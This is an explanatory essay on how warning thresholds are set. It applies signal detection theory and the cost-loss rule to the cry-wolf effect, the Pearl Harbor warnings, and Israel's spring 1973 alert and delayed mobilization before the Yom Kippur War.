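# False alarms, the cry-wolf effect and the threshold for issuing a warning

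## How the threshold for a warning is set

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. Anyone who has to warn of rare disasters, such as a weather forecaster, intelligence analyst or volcanologist, will give some false alarms, because they must decide before the event and the evidence is ambiguous. They will also have misses, which are events that happen without a warning. The warning threshold is the strength of evidence they require before issuing a warning. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

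Another worry about false alarms is the cry-wolf effect, a fall in compliance (the share of people who act on a warning) after earlier warnings came to nothing. The name comes from Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy cries "Wolf!" two or three times when there is no wolf. When one finally comes, the villagers ignore him and lose their sheep. We need evidence to determine how large the effect is and what other harm false alarms do. But judging whether a forecaster warned too often also requires some idea of how often she should have warned, and a fairly simple theory provides one.

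### Two overlapping curves

A yes-or-no warning can turn out in four ways.

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| Silence | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods that had one. The bottom row adds no further information, since events without a warning are misses and quiet periods without one are correct silences.

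Signal detection theory, the standard account of yes-or-no decisions on noisy evidence, explains why nobody can simply have both a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. It treats the strength of the evidence as a value on a single scale, from weak to strong. Values from quiet periods roughly form a bell curve, and values from the periods before a real event form a second curve further to the right that overlaps the first. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with the pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in glaucoma. In the paper's hypothetical figures, normal eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the threshold to 20 detects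 more cases of glaucoma but also causes more false alarms.

Signal detection theory came out of radar. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, traces it to the military problem of detecting aircraft. Tanner and Swets applied it to human vision in 1954, and Green and Swets set it out in a book in 1966.

Its usefulness lies in pulling apart two things that a simple score mixes up. Besides the threshold there is sensitivity: how well the evidence separates real threats from noise, wherever the threshold sits. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, which one can calculate from the two rates:

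d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people in a memory test for faces. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%; the other has 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so their memories are equally good, even though the first averages 84% correct and the second 74%. The second scores lower only because they are more willing to say yes. Two forecasters with very different false alarm records may likewise be equally good at reading the evidence.

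The ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from electronics) plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient and sensitivity stays fixed. It runs from the lower left corner, where no warnings are issued, to the upper right, where a warning is always issued. Swets and colleagues give an example from mammography in which radiologists send a woman for further examination whenever her chance of cancer is above 5%. They find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a 2% threshold, they find 95 and wrongly alarm 50. The value of d′ is 1.68 in the first case and 1.64 in the second, so the two points lie very nearly on the same curve, and accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. The choice depends on how many needless examinations are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

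Only better evidence, or better use of it, raises the whole curve. The area under the curve is a second measure of sensitivity, ranging from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that someone shown one real case and one harmless one will pick the real one. Wixted often prefers it to d′ for practical purposes, because real evidence rarely forms two bell curves of the same width.

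### What each error costs

Suppose that protective action costs C and averts a loss of L. Silence then costs L multiplied by the probability of the event, while a warning costs C whether the event comes or not. Warning is the cheaper choice when

probability of the event > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the cost-loss ratio. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to the fable. C is $60, because six villagers each lose an hour of work worth $10 when they respond to a shout. L is $600, because the wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, and if his probabilities are reliable, up to 90% of his shouts could be false alarms. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have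 been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

The link between this rule and the two curves is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often evidence of a given strength turns up before a real event than in a quiet period. In the picture it is the height of the right-hand curve divided by the height of the left-hand one, and on the ROC curve it is the slope. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the event before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterwards. If p is the base rate, meaning how often the event happens at all, the odds beforehand are p/(1 − p). A probability of C/L is the same as odds of C/(L − C). So the forecaster should warn when

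likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × C/(L − C)

Swets and colleagues give a more general formula, derived by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954, with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. The formula here is the case in which correctly not warning costs nothing, a hit and a false alarm each cost C, and a miss costs L. When a disaster is rare, (1 − p)/p is large, so a warning needs stronger evidence, but if the loss would be enormous, C/(L − C) is small, which reduces the evidence needed.

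Suppose a disaster strikes in 2% of months, the evidence has a d′ of 1.5, a warning costs 1 unit and the loss is 50. Then (1 − p)/p is 0.98/0.02, or 49, and C/(L − C) is 1/49, so the best likelihood ratio is their product, 1. This puts the threshold where the two curves cross, 0.75 standard deviations from each peak, and the normal distribution gives a hit rate of about 77% and a false alarm rate of about 23%. In 1,000 months, 20 will have disasters and 980 will be quiet. The table shows the results over those months for the best threshold and three others, using the same evidence.

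| Warn when the probability exceeds | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 18.7 | 1.3 | 490 | 96% | 575 |
| 2% (best) | 15.5 | 4.5 | 222 | 93% | 464 |
| 6% | 10 | 10 | 65 | 87% | 575 |
| 37% | 1.3 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 50% | 936 |

At the best threshold, about 93% of warnings are false. People tired of false alarms might ask for the policy in the bottom row, where half of the warnings come true. That policy catches one disaster in fifteen and costs nearly as much as issuing no warnings, which would cost 1,000.

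The evidence in this example is not especially poor. A d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an area of 0.86 under the ROC curve; Swets and colleagues report 0.81 for general radiologists judging mammograms unaided and 0.87 for the same radiologists with a statistical aid. Doubling d′ to 3, an extraordinary improvement, would cut the total cost to about 151, but 78% of the warnings would still be false because the base rate is so low. There are 980 opportunities for a false alarm and only 20 for a hit. McClelland makes the same point with a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 2% of a company's staff use drugs, 68 of every 1,000 employees will test positive, but only 19 of them will be users.

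The false alarm rate is the share of quiet periods with a warning, which is 23% in the example. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed, which is 93% in the example. Both figures can describe the same system on the same record. The rate matters to someone assessing an instrument, but people living under the sirens experience the ratio, which is what would drive a cry-wolf effect. The literature uses the terms loosely, and Roulston and Smith write "false alarm rate" when they mean the ratio.

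The rule also makes assumptions that fail in real cases. Protective action rarely averts the whole loss, and if it averts only a fraction f, the threshold rises to C/(fL). The rule assumes that everyone acts on a warning, but Roulston and Smith calculate that the best threshold can rise when false alarms make people less likely to act. It also assumes that a warning doesn't change the probability of the event, which is true of a tornado but quite possibly untrue of a military alert that an adversary can see. An authority has to set one threshold for people whose costs and losses differ. For a disaster with few precedents, the base rate and the shape of both curves are guesses. The formula is still useful in such cases, mostly for working out what someone must believe to defend the threshold they chose.

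### When nothing follows a warning

Every warning that is not followed by an event goes in the same cell of the table. The event can fail to follow for four quite different reasons, which the fable can illustrate.

- There was no threat. The boy heard the wind in the bushes and took it for a wolf. He was wrong about the world, though with noisy evidence and a low cost-loss ratio it may still have been right to shout.
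- A small probability did not come up. There was a wolf nearby, the boy put the chance of an attack at one in ten, and this was one of the other nine occasions. An honest 10% means just that.
- The threat moved to a later date. The wolf lay low and came back the following week. Whether the boy's warning was false now depends on how long the village keeps the question open.
- The response prevented the event. The villagers came running and the wolf fled. This is a self-negating warning, a success that looks exactly like a failure.

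Self-negating warnings are hard to score because the evidence of their success is something that did not happen. The problem is worse in fields where the response can prevent the event itself. Deterring an attacker, for example, also removes the evidence that the warning was correct. Evacuating people does not stop a hurricane, so observers can still see it arrive and count the warning as a hit.

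Even when the true reason is known, one outcome is very weak evidence about a threshold. In the worked example, a warning turns out false 93% of the time under the best policy and 87% of the time under the stricter policy of warning at 6%, so a single false alarm gives almost no indication of which policy produced it. If the months are independent, there is a slightly better than even chance that ten warnings in a row under the best policy will all be false. A miss is more informative but hardly conclusive, since the best policy misses 23% of disasters and the stricter one 50%. Roulston and Smith point out that even perfect probability forecasts would generate "false" alarms. Judging a threshold requires a long record, ideally with the probabilities written down in advance, to check whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

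Intelligence agencies seldom have such a record. McClelland complains that the public judges American agencies largely on two cases, the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and ignores the many times analysts correctly gave no warning.

Notorious errors do seem to move thresholds. McClelland gives an example from the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq War. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter jet fired two missiles into the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet, judged it not to be hostile and sent it a routine warning. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the failure to identify the threat in 1987 had probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false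 alarm.

That is a conjecture, and the two cases differ in more than the threshold. The Stark's radar also failed to detect the missiles themselves, a failure of sensitivity that changing the threshold would not have fixed. The experiments McClelland cites show only that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of misses and false alarms change. The actual harm from each error was presumably much the same in 1988 as in 1987. A disaster immediately changes which error a commander will be blamed for, and blame can push different people in opposite directions. By McClelland's account, American terrorism analysts learned that a miss is far more dangerous to them than a string of false alarms, while analysts of foreign weapons programmes learned after Iraq to hold back.

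### Warning now or waiting

A forecaster can usually wait for more evidence instead of deciding at once whether to warn. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) formalizes a similar choice in medicine, with two thresholds instead of one. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one she treats at once, and in between she orders a test. For someone watching a crisis, waiting serves the same purpose as the test, but it reduces lead time. If an evacuation takes two days, a certain warning with one day to go is worth much less than a doubtful one issued three days earlier. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security, and that seeking certainty can have dire consequences.

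*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models the decision of an intelligence analyst who must either alert her superior now or wait until she knows more. In each period, she uses the latest signal to update her probabilities and projects them forward. She then compares the expected cost of an alert now with that of an alert in each later period, and should send the alert when the expected cost is lowest now. The expected cost is the cost of the response plus the expected loss from an attack that arrives before the response is ready, which is the loss multiplied by the probability of such an attack. Waiting lowers the cost of the response, because the model discounts future costs, and allows time for another signal. But once an attack could arrive within the time the response needs, waiting also increases the expected loss.

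Blum and Paté-Cornell try the model on the days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Their imaginary analyst starts on 27 November and works in half-day steps. American radio intelligence still placed the Japanese carriers in home waters on 26 November, but from the next morning it detected no signals from them. The Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the silence as an ambiguous signal and assign it the same likelihood, 0.8, whether the fleet was at home or crossing the open Pacific.

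Blum and Paté-Cornell's reconstruction of American expectations from the documents gives Manila Bay an 85.5% chance of being the carriers' target and Oahu 9.5%. As late as 6 December, the model's probability of an attack on Oahu within a week is only 2.5%. Yet its best date for an Oahu alert is 2 December, five days before the attack, when the probability was too small to show on their graph. The alert comes so early because of the cost-loss ratio. They set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001, so, ignoring the discount, a one in 100,000 chance that the attack would come too soon for the response is enough to justify an alert.

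The Navy sent a warning on 27 November. *Pearl Harbor Warnings* quotes its opening as "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." The dispatch named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo as the expected target of an amphibious expedition, but did not mention Hawaii as a target. The warning is hard to place in a four-cell table because it was a hit as a warning of war but close to a miss for the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Blum and Paté-Cornell avoid this problem by giving each possible target a separate alert, with its own cost and lead time (two days for Oahu, a week for Singapore). An alert can then be justified for an unlikely target because the loss there would be so great.

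The date of 2 December is uncertain because it depends strongly on the assumed costs and lead times, above all on the loss from an unannounced attack. The researchers admit that only their own sense of history justifies these numbers, and they found no document in which American commanders weighed the cost of a false alert against that of a missed attack. The model also could not have corrected the belief that Manila was the likelier target, because it carries any error in the starting probability through to its result.

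The model's larger limitation is its treatment of false alarms. It assumes that the attack will come sooner or later, so that no alert is ever false, "only premature", and it counts the losses from a single alert. An analyst who used a threshold of one in 100,000 would probably have had grounds to alert Hawaii in many other weeks of 1941, and the fleet would have spent those weeks at sea when it should have been training. The model leaves out the losses from a tenth alert and how seriously anyone in Hawaii would have taken it after nine with no attack.

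## Israel in 1973: a costly alert in spring and a late one in October

Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack in the spring of 1973, and none came. In October it delayed calling up its reserves until the morning of the attack that began the Yom Kippur War. Many people argue that Israel's leaders were slow to order another alert because the spring one had been expensive and apparently needless. That would be a cry-wolf effect among a handful of people, and minutes of many of their meetings survive.

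Israel depended on warning because most of its army consisted of reservists living as civilians. According to the US Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an official history, Egypt had 260,000 troops and Syria 120,000. Israel could field 275,000, but only by calling up about 200,000 reservists, and keeping them mobilized for long would have wrecked the economy. The regular army was supposed to hold the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had reached in the 1967 war, while the reserves assembled. Israel's leaders expected at least two days' notice of an attack.

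### The spring alert

An earlier warning had not been followed by an attack. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, reported that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir called on 1 December. Eli Zeira, the new head of Military Intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Within weeks, Israel received news that Sadat had dropped the plan for the moment.

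In April new reports pointed to an attack in May. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* quotes minutes in which Zeira told ministers on 24 April that his sources expected Egypt and Syria to attack within the next month. He considered this unlikely because he believed Egypt knew it would lose, and he thought Sadat was exaggerating the threat for foreign audiences. Meir was less sure. She said that Israel's neighbours did not always act logically and that a war would still be a war even if it made no sense.

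Military Intelligence relied on what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike deep inside Israel from the air, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. In April, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter combat aircraft arrived in Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (Gelber, 2013) argues that these aircraft met Egypt's condition for going to war, so that even under the conception Israel could no longer rule out a war.

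Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, decided to prepare for war despite Zeira's dissent. Rabinovich (2025), in *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country and career*, describes the resulting redeployment, code-named Blue-White, for an attack expected in mid-May according to the reports. May passed quietly and the Egyptian army stood down, but Israel kept the alert in force until August.

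Historians disagree about what Blue-White involved. In the usual version, Israel mobilized some of its reserves and so deterred an attack. Gelber read the records of government and general staff meetings and found a much more limited response. Israel shared its intelligence with the White House and the CIA, updated its war plans down to the level of divisions and held several staff discussions. The government then told the army to be ready for war at the end of the summer. Reservists did report for duty that spring, but Gelber says they came for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

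This disagreement makes the cost hard to estimate. The secondary literature often gives a figure of just over $11 million, and other published figures are higher. It isn't obvious which expenses to count. One estimate may include only reservists' pay and fuel, while another adds equipment bought early, and if Gelber is right about the parade, the reservists' pay shouldn't be included at all. The $11 million is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. Some of the spending also presumably left the army better prepared in October, and that part shouldn't be counted as the cost of a false alarm.

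The May warning may not have been a false alarm. By Rabinovich's account, Sadat intended to attack that month but postponed at the request of Syria's president, Hafez Assad, who needed a few months to absorb new Soviet missiles and tanks. If so, the warning was wrong only about the date. Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, says that Soviet pressure stopped the war. If Blue-White itself deterred the attack, the warning was self-negating. Gelber argues from Egyptian memoirs that Egypt and Syria were not about to attack in May, so there was nothing to deter.

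His argument that deterrence did not prevent an attack in May looks strong, because preparations for the end of the summer could hardly have deterred one. It is harder to tell whether Sadat really planned to attack in May. The government's instruction to expect war at the end of the summer was a good forecast, because the war began on 6 October.

### From 1 to 6 October

Warnings had been accumulating for weeks. Rabinovich counts 11 from foreign intelligence sources in September alone. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to see Meir. Rabinovich says Hussein came to warn her of a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack, though Brookings' *Enigma* says exactly what he told her is still controversial.

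On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise along the canal that it had announced in advance. Copple explains that Egypt had held such exercises every year since the late 1960s, partly to get the Israelis used to seeing troops there. In signal detection terms, Egypt was making quiet periods look like the approach of war, which reduces sensitivity. Egypt also announced that it was calling up reservists for the exercise and then, on 4 October, that it was releasing 20,000 of them.

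The Syrian build-up had no such harmless precedent. Aerial photographs showed about 850 tanks near the Golan Heights, compared with 250 in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, compared with two. Military Intelligence attributed the build-up to Syria's fear of Israel, which had shot down 13 Syrian planes in September. On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of Military Intelligence's research division, assured Meir that the Egyptians were only exercising. He reminded her that Military Intelligence had been right in May, and he again called the risk of war low.

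During the night of 4 October, Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. According to the general staff's minutes, as reported by Israel National News, Zeira said he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed there. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert and reinforced the front lines, but did not call up the reserves. Israel State Archives' *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) shows that by then even Zeira was less certain of his estimate. The leaders thought war possible, perhaps on Yom Kippur, but were confident that the regular army could hold until the reserves arrived.

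Military Intelligence's written review that day listed many war preparations and then concluded that war was improbable. Most of the division's senior analysts on Egypt and Syria disagreed, but the leaders who read the review did not know this. In the evening Israel asked Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, to assure Egypt, Syria and the Soviet Union that it had no plans to attack.

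The next day's events come mostly from Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*.

| 6 October 1973 | |
|---|---|
| 03:50 | Meir's military secretary wakes her. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, has met an Egyptian source in London and reports that Egypt and Syria will attack that evening. |
| 07:30 | Meir reaches her office and reads the details of Zamir's report. |
| 08:05 | Meir, Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers discuss a reserve call-up and a pre-emptive strike. |
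| 10:15 | Meir promises the American ambassador that Israel will not strike first. |
| 12:00 | The full government meets. Dayan tells it to expect war at 18:00. |
| About 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack. Israeli radio comes back on the air and broadcasts call-up codes. |

Zamir's source was Ashraf Marwan, a senior Egyptian official, who put the probability of war at 99% and left 1% for Sadat to change his mind at the last minute. Even so, Dayan and Elazar disagreed about how many reserves to call up. Elazar wanted to mobilize the fighting forces on a large scale, while Dayan thought two divisions and the air force would do for the moment. Meir sided with Elazar because she thought Israel should be as well prepared as possible if war came. In effect she was applying the cost-loss rule. With the probability at 99%, the dispute was about how much the extra divisions would matter and what political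 harm calling them up might do, rather than about the evidence.

Elazar also wanted to strike first. Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War* quotes him as telling the meeting that this would give Israel a "huge advantage and save many lives". Dayan opposed the idea, and Meir rejected it because she expected to need American help. According to Ynetnews (2018), Zamir relayed a less drastic idea from his conversation with Marwan, which was to plant a news item showing Egypt that Israel knew the plan in detail. This would have been a deliberately self-negating warning, since the Egyptians might then have called off the attack.

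The meeting on mobilization began more than four hours after the telephone call, and the attack began about six hours after the meeting. The first 8,000 Egyptian soldiers crossed the canal and established bridgeheads. By the next morning the main Syrian force had broken through in the centre and south of the Golan Heights and nearly reached the bridges over the Jordan.

### Did the spring alert cause the delay?

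The best evidence that the spring alert influenced decisions in October concerns Zeira's reputation. Rabinovich writes that after May insiders praised him as the one general who had stayed calm, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him from then on. According to Shai, the belief that the Arabs feared Israel's army dated from 1971 but gained most of its strength in April 1973, when Zeira's estimate seemed to come true. In September Military Intelligence treated the new signs of war as false alarms. Shalev made the same argument to Meir, reminding her of May.

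Dayan and Elazar came to trust the man who had told them not to worry, unlike the villagers in the fable, who stopped trusting the boy who warned them. The two men had little reason for this trust, because even if the true chance of war in May had been as high as 30%, an adviser who always predicted peace would have had a 70% chance of being right.

There is less evidence that the cost of Blue-White made Israeli leaders hold back in October. They knew that they could not keep the reserves mobilized for long, but in the records of 5 and 6 October the reasons for holding back are military and diplomatic, and nobody mentions what Blue-White cost. Cost may still have influenced them, because people do not always state such concerns.

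Zeira thought war very unlikely in December 1972, before Blue-White, and he thought so again in April and October 1973, so the spring alert can't have caused his estimate. But Dayan and Elazar did less to override it in October. They had prepared for war over his objections in April, whereas in October they only put the regular army on alert, although Syrian preparations were far larger. Zeira's new standing could explain that, but so could several other things.

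One is the conception itself. The official inquiry after the war, the Agranat Commission, put "obdurate adherence" to it first among the reasons for the intelligence failure, according to notes on its partial report, *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* Copple writes that the conception led Zeira to watch Egypt's airfields for signs of preparation, because Egyptian doctrine called for opening a war with air strikes on Israeli airfields. Egypt had meanwhile decided to cross the canal with ground forces first.

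The leaders also trusted that a clear warning would come. The commission's second reason was Zeira's assurance that he could give notice in time for an orderly call-up. Shai quotes Zeira's promise in May to warn of any canal crossing beforehand, and thinks that Meir relied on Israel's spies inside the Egyptian government to provide that warning. Military Intelligence also had a special collection system in Egypt for use in an emergency, but Zeira refused to activate it.

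Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli historian of intelligence, puts much of the blame on Zeira personally. He argues that Zeira let his superiors believe the system was working when it was off, so they took its silence as a sign of peace. Silence from a device that is off has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind. If Bar-Joseph is right, Elazar may have applied a sensible threshold to false evidence. In Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, Bar-Joseph stresses that Military Intelligence had ample warnings and that its director and senior analysts held to their view until the last moment.

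Some leaders also feared that total mobilization would lead to escalation, according to *Interlude Complacent Alert*. That fear would have been a reason to hesitate even if the spring alert had cost nothing.

The last cause is confidence in the regular army. Even (2019), in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits Elazar with a clear approach to risk on 5 October because he raised the alert although Zeira thought war extremely unlikely. But Even concludes that Elazar and Dayan both failed to assess the risk that the regular army would struggle to contain an attack before the reserves arrived. Leaders who believe the regulars can hold have little reason to mobilize the reserves, even if they think war is quite likely.

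The spring alert probably contributed to the delay by making Zeira harder to overrule. Calling it the main cause overstates its role, because the other beliefs would have been reasons against a call-up even without Blue-White.

### How likely did war have to be?

The cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of when a call-up would have paid for itself.

If each reservist cost the economy $30 a day in lost work and upkeep, an assumed but plausible figure for the time, calling up 200,000 would have cost $6 million a day, or $12 million for two days and $42 million for a week. The usual cost estimate for all of Blue-White would cover less than two days of this, which suggests that a full call-up would have been much more expensive than the spring alert.

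StrategyPage's *The 1973 October War Shapes Israel 2013* reports that Israel had lost about 500 tanks by 10 October, and that Israel acknowledged losing 102 aircraft in the war, over half of them in the first three days. At assumed prices of $400,000 for a tank and $3 million for an aircraft, 500 tanks and 52 aircraft would be worth $356 million. The table shows how likely an attack during the call-up would have to be for the call-up to be worthwhile.

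| What an early call-up averts | Two-day call-up | One-week call-up |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the equipment losses ($36 million) | 34% | Never worthwhile |
| Half of the equipment losses ($178 million) | 7% | 24% |
| Half of the equipment losses and 500 deaths, at $500,000 each ($428 million) | 3% | 10% |

More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war, so 500 is not an unreasonably high number, but nobody knows how much an earlier call-up would have saved. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) cites the memoir of a deputy division commander in Sinai. His account of the failed counterattacks of 8 and 9 October suggests that the first battles might have gone no better, and perhaps worse, with the reserves in place. Ynetnews reports that the emergency depots meant to equip the reserves were nearly empty. If the reserves had arrived two days earlier, they could at least have found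 these problems before the fighting started.

In May 1973 Roger Merrick, a State Department analyst, put the chance of war within six months at better than even unless Washington offered a credible peace initiative, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*. Spread evenly over 26 weeks, a 50% chance is about 2.6% a week. Raising that to the 24% needed for a week-long call-up would take evidence about 12 times more likely before a war than in a quiet week. A routine Egyptian exercise is much weaker evidence than that. Three times as many Syrian tanks as in May, together with the sudden departure of the Soviet families, could plausibly have been strong enough.

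But this calculation uses the losses that Israel actually suffered. On 5 October Elazar and Dayan expected the regular army to hold, which puts them in the top row of the table. In that row, counting equipment alone, a one-week call-up is never worthwhile and even a two-day one requires a 34% chance of war. Their decision followed from that expectation, so a more realistic estimate of what 1,400 Syrian tanks could do to a thin line of defenders would have helped, as would a lower threshold.

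### Lowering the threshold after a surprise

Three scholars of surprise attack doubted that the obvious reform after one, warning earlier and on weaker evidence, would work. The 1973 war is an important case for all three. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that a more sensitive warning system lowers the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, which make people less sensitive to warnings. Michael Handel, in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), pointed out that mobilizing may lead the enemy to postpone or cancel an attack, and nobody can then tell whether the mobilization was justified. Ephraim Kam, in *Surprise Attack* (1988), described how a victim who has been through repeated alerts without an attack learns to discount the next signs of one.

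Handel's point about hindsight fits the spring of 1973 well, since historians still disagree about why no attack came in May. The case gives less support to the claim that false alarms reduce the response to later warnings. Only one alert and one late mobilization are involved, at least four other causes contributed to the delay, and there is no comparable country without a spring alert to show what would have happened otherwise.

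In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's centre for the study of analysis, Davis (2003) agrees that officials remember false warnings and worry about paying for unnecessary defences, and that both can delay action. He proposes judging warnings by how much they limit damage and relying less on predicting the day of an attack. A homeowner with good locks and lights is safer even without knowing when the burglar will come. For Israel this would have meant planning for the regular army to face a surprise attack alone for a day or more. Shai thinks such planning would have led to an order to withdraw the soldiers from the canal forts as soon as they had reported the attack. Instead, many stayed in outposts that the Egyptians surrounded on the first night.

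Copple gives similar advice. She thinks that military plans should start from ambiguous warning, meaning an enemy's posture and readiness to fight, and should not require anything clearer. She describes a planning session at which American officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Israel's plan in 1973 needed 48 hours of unmistakable notice. Copple points out that Egypt therefore didn't have to hide its army, because it only needed to supply enough contrary evidence to delay the call-up by two days.

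Copple argues convincingly against waiting for certainty, but it is less clear how often a country should act without it. She offers Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, with American and British warnings three months ahead, and contrasts it with a series of misses. She does not count the times an army massed on a border and then withdrew without attacking, so she cannot estimate the burden of acting on ambiguous warnings. That burden might have been too great for Israel, which could not keep its reserves mobilized for long. Her advice is easier to follow for measures that a country can sustain, such as Elazar's alert of the regular army, than for a full call-up.

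Copple sees the same mistakes in Israel's failure to anticipate the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence had obtained the attack plan, which it called Jericho Wall, more than a year earlier, but officials dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They believed that Hamas could not carry it out and that the likely Israeli response would deter Hamas from trying. These beliefs closely resemble the conception of 1973, but Copple does not attribute the failure to earlier false alarms. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) instead argues that leaders' political priorities reinforced the prevailing view of the enemy when the two agreed and overrode estimates of a high probability of war when they did not. If that is correct, analysts would have achieved little by lowering their threshold for warning, because the resistance came from the leaders they were warning.

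*Early Warning Revisited*, an Israeli army study, proposes supplementing traditional warnings of an attack with warnings about changes that undermine Israel's assumptions about its enemies. Intelligence officers and commanders would look for these changes together. In April 1973, such a warning would have been about the foreign aircraft that had just arrived in Egypt. By Gelber's account, the general staff noticed the aircraft and drew the right conclusion, but ignored its own instructions when the time came.

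## Alerts that can bring on the war they guard against

Calling up the reserves in October 1973 would have cost Israel money, and some of its leaders feared that it would also lead to war. The simple cost-loss rule does not account for this risk. An adversary who sees a military alert may take it for the first stage of an attack and strike first, so a false alarm can cause a war that would not otherwise have happened.

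### How a precaution becomes a threat

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a RAND Corporation paper, begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be glad if the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether such fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect even between two rational players who understood their predicament.

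Simple arithmetic shows how two countries' fears of each other might compound. Suppose each has a 2% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and adds to this half of the chance that the other will attack. Each country's chance of attacking settles at 4%, because 4% is 2% plus half of 4%. If each adds nine-tenths instead of half, it settles at 20%. Neither country wants war any more than before, but each is more likely to attack because it thinks the other might.

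Alerts can help bring on a war because many preparations for defending against an attack look the same as preparations for launching one. A country might load its bombers and move its commanders into bunkers in either case.

To add provocation to the cost-loss rule, let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that war is coming anyway. Staying quiet has an expected cost of pL. An alert costs C, and if war was coming it leaves a share m of the loss unprevented. If no war was coming, the alert provokes one with probability q. Its expected cost is therefore C + pmL + (1 − p)qL, and alerting is the cheaper choice when

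p > (C/L + q)/(1 − m + q)

The table shows the resulting threshold in three situations.

| Chance that the alert provokes a war (q) | C/L = 0.02, alert averts half the loss | C/L close to 0, alert averts half the loss | C/L close to 0, alert averts a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 13% | 9% | 33% |
| 20% | 31% | 29% | 67% |

An enormous possible loss justifies an alert on almost no evidence only if the alert cannot provoke a war, because a provoked war would be as terrible as the expected one. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's Pearl Harbor model, the assumed costs justified alerting Oahu at a probability of about one in 100,000. If the alert had carried even a 1% chance of starting a war that Japan did not otherwise intend, the threshold would have been about one in 100.

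In the formula, a provoked war causes the full loss L. If the alert also reduces the loss in that war, the 13% in the table falls to about 9%. An alert may also deter an attack, which counts as preventing the loss and so reduces m. Whether a particular alert will deter or provoke is usually hardest to estimate, because it depends on what the adversary already believes.

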